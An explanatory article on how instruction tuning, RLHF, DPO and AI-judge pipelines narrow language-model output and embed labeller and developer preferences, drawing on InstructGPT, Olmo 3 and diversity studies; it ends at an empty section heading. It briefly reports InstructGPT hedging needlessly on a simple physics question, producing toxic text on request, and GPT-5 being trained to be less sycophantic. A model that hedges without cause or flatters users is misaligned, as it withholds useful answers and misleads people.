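# What instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback cost: lost output diversity and labeller bias

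## How a pretrained model is turned into an assistant

A large language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their chat assistants from these networks in two phases. In pretraining, they fit the network to an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they adjust it with a much smaller set of examples and judgements until it responds to requests. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are the classic methods of post-training, and RLHF became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Both methods make a model far more useful, but they also reduce the variety of its output and build in the judgements of whoever supplied the training labels.

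### The base model

A model that has been through pretraining and nothing else is a base model. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for any stretch of text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Write x for the prompt, y for a continuation and yₜ for the t-th token of that continuation. The probability that a model π gives to the whole continuation is a product, in which the upright bar means "given":

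π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A base model defines a probability distribution over continuations of a prompt rather than a single answer. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats, so two runs on the same prompt will usually differ.

How much they differ depends partly on a setting called the temperature, T. The network first computes a score s(w) for each token w, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

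P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

The sum runs over every token w′ in the vocabulary. At T = 1, the program samples from the distribution as the model learned it. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at T = 1, these become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19 per cent at T = 2. According to the lecture notes *Text Generation* by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), peaked distributions lead to repetitive text and flat ones to incoherent text.

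Slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* compare three sampling rules on the prompt "The city of Paris is…". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token (the limit as T falls to zero), produces "the capital of France". Sampling from the full distribution produces "accordion Tuesday gravel", a somewhat exaggerated example. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, here those that together make up 90 per cent of the probability, and produces a remark about the city's architecture. The variety a user sees therefore depends on both the distribution, which post-training changes, and the rule for drawing from it.

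Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how two models continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling, the rights of plant breeders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, gave Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences and stopped. Both models named Bush, but the base model had no training signal for where a useful reply ends. A base model may not answer a direct question at all. It may continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy, because that extends the pattern.

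Pretraining fits a model to the statistics of text, but users want it to serve their own purposes. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered*. Developers can't train directly on the user's purpose for many requests, such as a request for something funny, because nobody can write that purpose down as a formula. They can instead train the model to imitate good answers, or infer from people's judgements what makes an answer good and train the model towards that. Most do both, in that order.

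### Supervised fine-tuning

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is the imitation step. Developers assemble requests, each paired with the answer the model should give. Labellers, the people who write or judge answers for training, wrote most of the early examples; other models now write many of them. A template adds special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Training then goes on with the same loss as in pretraining, the cross-entropy:

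L_SFT = −E[ log π(y | x) ] = −E[ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here E is the average over the training pairs, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is higher when the model gives the example answer a lower probability. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the total, which means raising the probability of each token in the answer. The tokens of the request do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to produce replies rather than requests. Developers also change the weights in smaller steps than in pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, Lambert gives a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

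Lambert's companion code trains a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a small set of human-written examples, and prints sample outputs every 50 steps. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers. After only a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers to the same prompts and ends them properly.

### Comparisons and the reward model

An SFT example shows the model one good answer, but not which other answers would have been nearly as good or which ones it should avoid. Preference-based fine-tuning adds that information by using comparisons between whole answers. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In the standard procedure, the SFT model generates two answers to a prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. y_w denotes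 the preferred answer (the winner) and y_l the rejected one (the loser).

To learn from these choices, developers need an assumption about how quality produces them. Nearly all use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the difference between two rewards fixes the chance that a labeller prefers one answer to the other:

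P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73 per cent, a lead of 2 to about 88 and a lead of 3 to about 95. The chance depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it. The formula also treats disagreement as noise around one underlying score, which Lambert describes as a useful approximation that often works well.

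The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually start from a copy of the SFT model and add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. They then fit it to the comparisons by minimising

L_RM = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

A pair contributes about 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Developers usually train on the comparisons only once, because further passes tend to cause overfitting. The trained reward model can then be used in place of the labellers to score millions of answers they never saw.

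### Training against the reward

The SFT model now becomes the starting point for a new round of training, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, π_ref. The aim is to make π produce answers with high rewards without letting it drift too far from the reference:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This time the average runs over answers that π itself generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

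KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

The penalty is zero when π and the reference model give every answer the same probability. If π gives an answer ten times the probability that the reference model does, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the objective subtracts 0.23 from that answer's reward. A larger β therefore keeps π closer to the reference model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) instead writes the penalty with 1/β in front, so a larger β weakens it.

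Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it was fitted on, so a model that strays far from the reference can get unreliable high scores. Second, the penalty is meant to preserve variety and stop the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers, a risk the method's designers recognized early on.

Generating text involves discrete random draws, so developers cannot differentiate this objective in the ordinary way and use reinforcement learning instead. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score at each token, and the gap between the actual and expected outcome is that token's advantage. PPO then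 makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. It also limits the size of each update. Once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, say 20 per cent, since the model wrote the batch, further movement brings no gain. The KL penalty, by contrast, discourages the model from moving too far from the reference model over the whole of training. PPO is computationally demanding because it uses four large networks (the model in training, the reference, the reward model and the value function). Group relative policy optimisation, a newer variant, drops the value function and compares each answer's score with the average for other answers to the same prompt.

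Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is a shortcut to the same objective. They started from its known exact solution and turned it round, so that the reward appears as a function of the model's own probabilities: apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, r(x, y) equals β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). That leftover term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that needs only the comparisons and two models:

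L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward-model loss. Minimising it widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, relative to the gap under the reference model, and the loss gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as PPO. In later comparisons that Lambert reviews, reinforcement learning performed slightly better, though many developers still choose DPO because it is simpler and needs less compute.

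The sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO became standard with InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Recipes have since grown. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, replaces the reward model. Several developers now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into a final one; Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. This makes it hard to tell which stage caused a particular behaviour in a finished commercial model.

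### What the training is meant to remove

Training a model to be an assistant is partly meant to narrow its output. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that reproduced its training text faithfully might repeat it about half the time. Developers want the model to retain information about the misconception so that it can recognise and correct it, but they don't want it stated in half of the answers. Similarly, public code contains many common mistakes and less excellent work. A coding assistant should favour the excellent work even where it is rare, so narrowing can mean making unusual outputs more likely.

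Developers also want to reduce abusive text, invented facts and off-topic replies, such as the answer about the president that mentioned plant breeders. Making these rarer also makes the model's outputs less varied, but nothing of value is lost, so a measured fall in variety does not by itself show damage.

Post-training has two drawbacks. The first is that it may remove good answers along with bad ones. Dierking and colleagues accept that post-training is meant to narrow a model's output, but point out that the same pressure can make legitimate alternatives less likely. For example, an assistant that suggests Luna to everyone who asks for a cat's name makes no mistake in any single conversation, but it no longer offers thousands of other good names.

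The other drawback is labeller bias. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not to human values at large. If the people who compare answers like long replies, familiar phrasing or one side of a political question, the reward model will score those things higher too. It gives each answer a single score, which doesn't separate the labellers' taste from the quality of the answer.

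## The training data and the people who label it

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, so it matters who those people were, what instructions they followed and how often they disagreed. OpenAI published unusually full details of all three for its 2022 model InstructGPT. Many later projects have used other models for much of the labelling, and the largest companies now publish far less about the people who still do it.

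### The contractors behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The contractors wrote example answers, ranked answers from the models in training and later judged the finished models. The researchers kept the group small so they could work closely with it, and they settled difficult cases in a shared chat room.

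The project used three datasets. The SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts, each with a written answer. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves labour because ordering four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ordering nine yields 36. The reward model therefore learned from roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped. The PPO dataset had 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

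Contractors wrote most of the SFT prompts. Customers supplied about 80 per cent of the reward-model prompts and all of the PPO prompts by typing them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. For most of the project, OpenAI took these customers from a waiting list that it had started with its own employees. More than 96 per cent of the prompts were in English. About 46 per cent of the customers' requests asked for a piece of writing, and another 11 per cent asked for ideas. Such requests have many good answers, and how a labeller ranks those answers depends heavily on the labeller's taste.

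For the training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because these were what they "really care about". Training for harmlessness would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they left the design of refusals to future work. As a result, InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even where that could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

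The researchers asked contractors to reward humility about what one can know, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Between models of equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. SFT and PPO for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

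The researchers judged InstructGPT mainly by the preferences of contractors they had selected and instructed. Other measures support the claim that it improved on GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. However, it scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard tests.

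### How screening selects whose judgement counts

Candidates had to pass a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked model answers, and the researchers again checked for agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

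OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used the last question to get some breadth among the labellers. It made the final choice subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75 per cent agreement on flags and rankings and a score of 6 for the written answers.

It is hard to do without some test of this kind, because a project needs to screen out contractors who label carelessly or who cannot recognise a slur in abusive text. But three of the four parts measured how closely a candidate's judgement matched the researchers' own, so someone who ranked answers differently out of conviction would get the same low score as someone who was careless. The cut-off was also fairly demanding. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so a contractor who reached 75 per cent agreed with the researchers about as often as researchers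 had agreed with each other, though on a different task.

The test therefore selected for both competence and shared taste, and the published figures don't separate the two. In *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, the philosophers of science González Barman, Lohse and de Regt object to this sort of homogeneity. They argue that a model can give balanced answers even if individual evaluators aren't balanced, and that several evaluators with clear and differing standpoints may expose one another's blind spots. Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental, but it gives a reason to keep some of the people a test of agreement would reject.

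Information about the contractors themselves comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of them answered. About half identified as Southeast Asian and about a third as white. By nationality, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Around three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Because 22 per cent is only four people, a few different answers would change these percentages noticeably. Finding out whether such traits change the labels would require other data.

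### What the agreement figures measure

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are no ties and that each labeller picks the generally favoured answer with probability p. Two labellers agree if both pick it or both pick the other one:

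P(agreement) = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 72.6 per cent then corresponds to a p of about 0.84, which in the Bradley-Terry model is a reward difference of about 1.6.

This calculation treats disagreement as random error that any contractor might make on any pair. The agreement rate would be the same if 84 per cent of labellers always favoured one kind of answer and 16 per cent always favoured the other. Collecting more labels per pair would cancel out random errors but not a lasting difference in taste, and a single reward would reflect the majority's taste. Ouyang and colleagues could hardly tell which case applied, because they had only one contractor label most of the comparisons to save money.

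The researchers checked whether the model had merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals. They hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of its work for training. These held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. They also agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, so there is no sign that the screened contractors were unusually like-minded. The researchers also split the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6 per cent.

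Both results are good evidence against overfitting to particular people, but much weaker evidence that the model suits people in general, because the held-out labellers were contractors from the same two vendors and the five groups all came from the screened pool. The comparison with GPT-3 was also an easy one. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task at all, and people who disagree about politics, tone or length can still agree that an answer should attempt it.

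Agreement also depends on how a project trains its labellers. Annotators for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, received individual reports on their errors and attended group debriefings to align how they read the guidelines. High agreement after such training shows that annotators learned to apply the guidelines in the same way, which is useful if the guidelines are right. By contrast, the 3,603 annotators for the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), who lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, were told to follow their own opinion and no external standard. The researchers also wanted to collect their disagreements.

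### Olmo 3 and the shift to model-written data

InstructGPT's figures are much smaller than those of a current model. The Allen Institute for AI documents a recent pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), including the number of prompts from each source, and has released the data. The institute made two main versions from the same base model: Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly.

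| | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | about 13,000 | about 2.3 million | about 2.2 million |
| Main source of the answers | about 40 contractors | two teacher models | many sources, including GPT-4.1 |
| Preference data | rankings for 33,000 prompts | 200,000 pairs | about 260,000 pairs |
| How the better answer was picked | contractors ranked them | the larger model's answer wins | the same rule, plus GPT judges |
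| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,000 | about 105,000 | about 172,000 |

The Think examples are reasoning traces, written records of a model working through a problem. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) name QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, as the source of the traces. The prompts are mostly about mathematics and programming, and only about 4 per cent of those in the version for the smaller model come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. For Instruct, the share is 14 per cent, and the rest includes logic puzzles, safety prompts and nearly 230,000 examples of using software tools. The developers also replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones by GPT-4.1. This difference in sources makes the two versions useful for tracing where variety disappears.

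The developers labelled the preference pairs in Think without anyone comparing the answers. They gave each prompt to Qwen3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and to a much weaker model with 0.6 billion, then recorded the first answer as preferred and the second as rejected. This method, called delta learning, assumes that the difference between the two answers is informative even if neither is better than what the model in training could write. A test on a 7-billion-parameter development model, which initially averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks, supports this. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone reduced the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

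Instruct also has pairs of this kind, along with pairs picked by a GPT judge. The developers first tried a better judge and stronger models to write the answers, but saw no improvement over their older data, probably because the answers were all so good that the judge was choosing between near equals. When they included answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average score rose from 55.4 to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the rule-labelled ones raised it to 60.4.

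People still shaped the result, although they labelled almost nothing. The developers removed reasoning traces with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values". No other country's political values appear in that list of filters. The filter is a sensible precaution against picking up a teacher model's politics, but it is also a political judgement by the staff who wrote it. The developers also limited WildChat to 35 per cent of the preference prompts, remarking that anyone who had read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same. When several candidate models had similar scores, they put questions to each and chose partly by their impressions, which they call a "vibe test", so a few employees' sense of what a good assistant sounds like helped decide which model the public got.

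### AI judges and written principles

Large companies have made the same shift. Meta collected about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. A year later, most of the training data for Llama 3 was model-generated, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about such data.

An AI judge can replace the labeller in preference training with little other change. A developer shows a model the prompt, two answers and some criteria, and records its choice as the preferred answer. The loss functions for the reward model and for DPO stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the judge can also replace the reward model. For open-ended chat, Olmo 3's developers had Qwen3 32B score each answer between 0 and 1.

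In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes principles for the model in a document called a constitution, then prompts a model to answer in line with them. Those answers are treated as preferred over answers written without the principles, and training continues much as it does with human comparisons. Claude's constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included statements encouraging the model to consider non-Western perspectives. With Claude 3, Anthropic added a statement on respect for disability rights.

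The main argument for this approach is that outsiders can read the principles and dispute them, which is hardly possible with the reasons behind 100,000 labeller choices. Anthropic contrasts these explicit values with the values that human feedback sets implicitly. A written principle also applies to every prompt, while a labeller may be tired or may have misread the guidelines. But somebody has to choose the principles, and Chalkidis concludes that in all the projects surveyed this was most likely the development team, acting for its employer. For half of the model families, the documents contain no information about who chose them. Broad principles such as respect or fairness also need interpreting, and a model does this with whatever leanings it picked up from its training text and labellers.

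*TaP* (2025), which presents a framework for generating preference data automatically, tested how closely AI judges follow people by having both compare the same 300 pairs of answers. The people agreed with each other nearly 80 per cent of the time. Agreement between people and models was close to that or higher, reaching 90.33 per cent, and the models agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time. *TaP* treats this as evidence that model labels reliably reflect human preferences.

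By the formula above, if people agree with each other 80 per cent of the time, each picks the generally favoured answer about 89 per cent of the time. A judge that always picked the favoured answer would then agree with a randomly chosen person 89 per cent of the time, more often than two people agree with each other. An AI judge can therefore score very well on such a test by always siding with the majority, which may make a high score less reassuring. Siding with the majority helps when the minority made a mistake, but it loses the minority's view when that view reflects a different but reasonable taste. Adding more AI judges would help little because they agree with each other so often.

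Judges also have biases. The GPT judge for Olmo 3 tended to prefer longer answers, and in a fifth of its pairs the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Preferring the larger model's answer, a rule that needs no judge, also favoured length because larger models write longer answers. The developers therefore dropped chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on mathematics at that stage, but staff almost always preferred it. The developers could correct for length because they knew to look for it and could count tokens, but a judge's slant on a moral or political question is much harder to measure.

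### What the laboratories disclose

Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the published documents of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Most of the answers came from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic's researchers, for example, reported in 2022 that they had hired workers in the United States, mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Unlike OpenAI, they did not filter workers by agreement, and they mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They also published about 160,000 of the workers' comparisons.

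The documents from 2025 contain much less. For Claude 4, Anthropic stated that it works with several data-work platforms, which engage and manage the people who choose between outputs and test the model for safety problems. Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions human-generated data from vendors, combined with synthetic data. OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and to follow the company's safety policies, but gave no details of any labellers. Chalkidis found nothing about how annotators were hired or prepared for any version of Gemma or Qwen, although Alibaba briefly described its labelling criteria for Qwen 2.5, such as truthfulness and conciseness.

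In these 2025 documents, the companies did not disclose how many people labelled data for their newest models, where those people lived, how the companies selected them, what full instructions they worked under or how many comparisons they made. The survey was last updated in September 2025, so it does not cover later releases. It also does not cover pay or the total cost of labelling. For InstructGPT, 17 of the 19 contractors who answered a separate survey agreed that their pay was fair.

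One company's secrecy about its labellers also affects models made elsewhere. Anyone can look up which prompts went into Olmo 3's preference data and which answer was preferred. But the preferred answer usually came from Qwen3 32B, and Alibaba has published nothing about the people whose judgements shaped that model.

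## How output variety is measured and at which stage it falls

To find out which training step narrows a model's output, researchers take a copy of the model after each step, sample several answers to the same prompts and score how much the answers differ. The results depend partly on what counts as a difference, because two answers can express the same idea in different words or opposite ideas in nearly the same words.

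### Four measures applied to three answers

Suppose someone asks a model three times whether to learn Latin and gets these answers:

- A: "Yes, Latin is worth learning."
- B: "Definitely, it will repay the effort."
- C: "No, Latin is not worth learning."

For wording, the usual measure counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of n words (in practice, tokens). The three answers contain 17 words, 13 of them different, so the share of distinct single words is 0.76. A and B have no words in common and as a pair score the maximum of 1, although they give the same advice. A and C disagree, but score only 0.64. Studies usually average the score over runs of one to five tokens. They also correct it for length, since long texts repeat more words. The corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), is

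EAD = U / ( V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)ᵀ) )

U is the number of distinct n-grams, T is the total number of n-grams, and V is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the expected number of distinct n-grams in T random draws. For a 17-word text, the denominator is almost exactly 17, so the correction matters only for much longer texts.

To measure variety in meaning, researchers use an embedding model, commonly Sentence-BERT, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. If three texts had pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score would be 0.2. Two texts that disagree can still be rated as similar because they are about the same topic.

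A third measure uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to estimate how likely one answer is to entail another and how likely it is to contradict it. Each pair's score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions. The diversity score is again 1 minus the average over pairs, so a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. A perfect NLI model would give A and B a score of 1 and the other two pairs −1, for a diversity of 1.33. Three answers that all said yes would have a diversity of 0.

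The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different answers. It starts from a square table of the similarities between all the answers, divided by the number of answers. The eigenvalues λ of this table add up to 1 and show how evenly the answers spread over unrelated directions of meaning:

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ log λ )

Three identical answers score 1 and three unrelated ones score 3. Two identical answers and one unrelated answer give eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and a score of 1.9. With the similarities assumed above, the answers about Latin score about 1.6. Studies often compute the Vendi score from the same embeddings as the distance measure, so, as Karouzos and colleagues point out, agreement between the two does not independently confirm either result.

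None of these measures accounts for quality, so a model that produced random words would score very high on variety of wording and probably on variety of meaning too.

### Variety within and across prompts

Per-input diversity is the variety among many answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts. Across-input diversity is the variety in a set that contains one answer to each of many prompts. If D is any of the measures above and Oᵢ is the set of answers to prompt i, then

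per-input diversity = (1/N) × Σ D(Oᵢ)

across-input diversity = D(the first answer from each of O₁ … O_N)

A model that always suggests Luna for a cat and Rex for a dog has no per-input diversity on those prompts but some across-input diversity. A model that answers every question in the same style will score low on across-input diversity as well.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) was the first careful comparison of SFT and RLHF on both kinds of variety. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and used PPO to train the SFT model against it. To measure variety, they sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs at a temperature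 of 1.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model's summaries beat reference summaries more often than the SFT model's did, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, a kind of text neither model had trained on. Quality dropped by about the same amount from posts to articles for both models, so RLHF did not improve generalisation in this task. It did in instruction following, where the researchers tested existing models from the AlpacaFarm project. RLHF generalised much better than SFT to prompts that chain several instructions together, which differ greatly from the training prompts.

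In summarisation, the RLHF model's outputs for a single input varied much less than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. Its outputs across different inputs varied only slightly less. To see whether the reward model alone was responsible, Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. These summaries were about as varied across inputs as the SFT model's own, or more so, so the small loss across inputs must come at least partly from training against the reward. The same trends appeared in OPT, another family of Meta models, at several sizes.

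The same paper found no meaningful difference between the SFT and RLHF models on the logical measure, within or across inputs. Its initial experiments on instruction following showed no meaningful difference in diversity at all, so the finding of a large loss rests on summaries. The researchers suspect the measures are responsible, because they suit outputs of about a sentence, while instruction-following models write longer answers and RLHF models write the longest.

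Kirk and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty reduced per-input diversity, even though the penalty should preserve variety. Quality also fell, as they expected. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger penalty coefficient (β) will restore variety.

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, not with the base model, so their figures don't show how much variety the model had lost before RLHF began.

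### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 published checkpoints (saved copies) of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models, which the Allen Institute made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, everyday instructions, stories and contested questions of value. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6. They removed Think's reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only final answers.

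The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning, measured by embedding distance, each stage removed or restored on average.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended with similar amounts of variety but lost it at different stages. Think was trained on reasoning traces from two teacher models, and nearly all of its loss came at SFT, with little more at DPO. Instruct, whose training answers came from more sources, had more variety left when DPO started and lost much more of it there. In both, the average distance between answers fell from 0.32 to just over 0.1, and the Vendi score, which here estimates how many effectively different answers sixteen samples contain, fell from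 about 3.4 to 1.8.

The losses vary widely around these averages from task to task. Instruct lost more variety at SFT than at DPO on nine tasks and more at DPO on the other six. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, SFT removed 8 per cent of the variety and DPO removed 48 per cent. On PRISM, which includes questions about values, SFT removed 65 per cent and DPO removed 11 per cent. Both finished versions kept only 22 per cent of the base model's variety on PRISM, among their lowest figures for any task.

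In story writing, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both versions, which means each tended to write much the same kind of story each time. However, an AI judge preferred their stories to those of the base model 97 per cent of the time.

RL-Zero's 93 per cent is limited evidence that the loss of variety can be avoided, because these models had also changed much less in other respects. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they got between 50 and 61 per cent right at the first attempt, against 56 for the base model, 80 for Instruct and 93 for Think. The judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They probably kept the base model's variety partly because their behaviour had changed so little overall.

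### Wording, meaning and the role of reasoning

Variety in wording often rose while variety in meaning fell. For stories, Think's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models use varied phrasing for nearly the same content. On GSM8K, however, Think's EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

The rise may also be due as much to the base model as to the tuned ones. EAD counts repetition within an answer as well as between answers, and a base model that doesn't stop when its answer is complete can repeat itself at length. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compared answers of matched length from the earlier model OLMo 2 and measured a loss of variety in both wording and meaning. So a user might notice repeated ideas, repeated phrases or both, depending on the model and the task.

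The logical measure changed less than the measure of meaning. On PRISM, it was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. So Think's answers to the same question still contradicted one another fairly often, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

Unlike Instruct, Think writes out its reasoning before answering, so the researchers tested whether the reasoning was narrowing the answers. They gave Think an empty reasoning section, which made it answer directly, and concluded that this recovered no variety on any task. Their detailed figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries. The embedding distance doubled for summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.16 to 0.32, and more than doubled for one of the two sets of news articles, from 0.09 to 0.22. On the 12 tasks other than summarising, it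 rose by less than 0.05 or fell.

Without reasoning, Think's summaries also got much worse. Their win rate against reference summaries fell from 38 to 13 per cent for Reddit posts and from 98 to 50 per cent for the news articles. Much of the recovered variety may therefore come from bad summaries. Think was also trained to reason before answering, so the test used it in a way it wasn't trained for. The experiment suggests that most of the narrowing comes from the trained weights, but summarisation is an exception that still needs explaining.

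### What the comparison cannot separate

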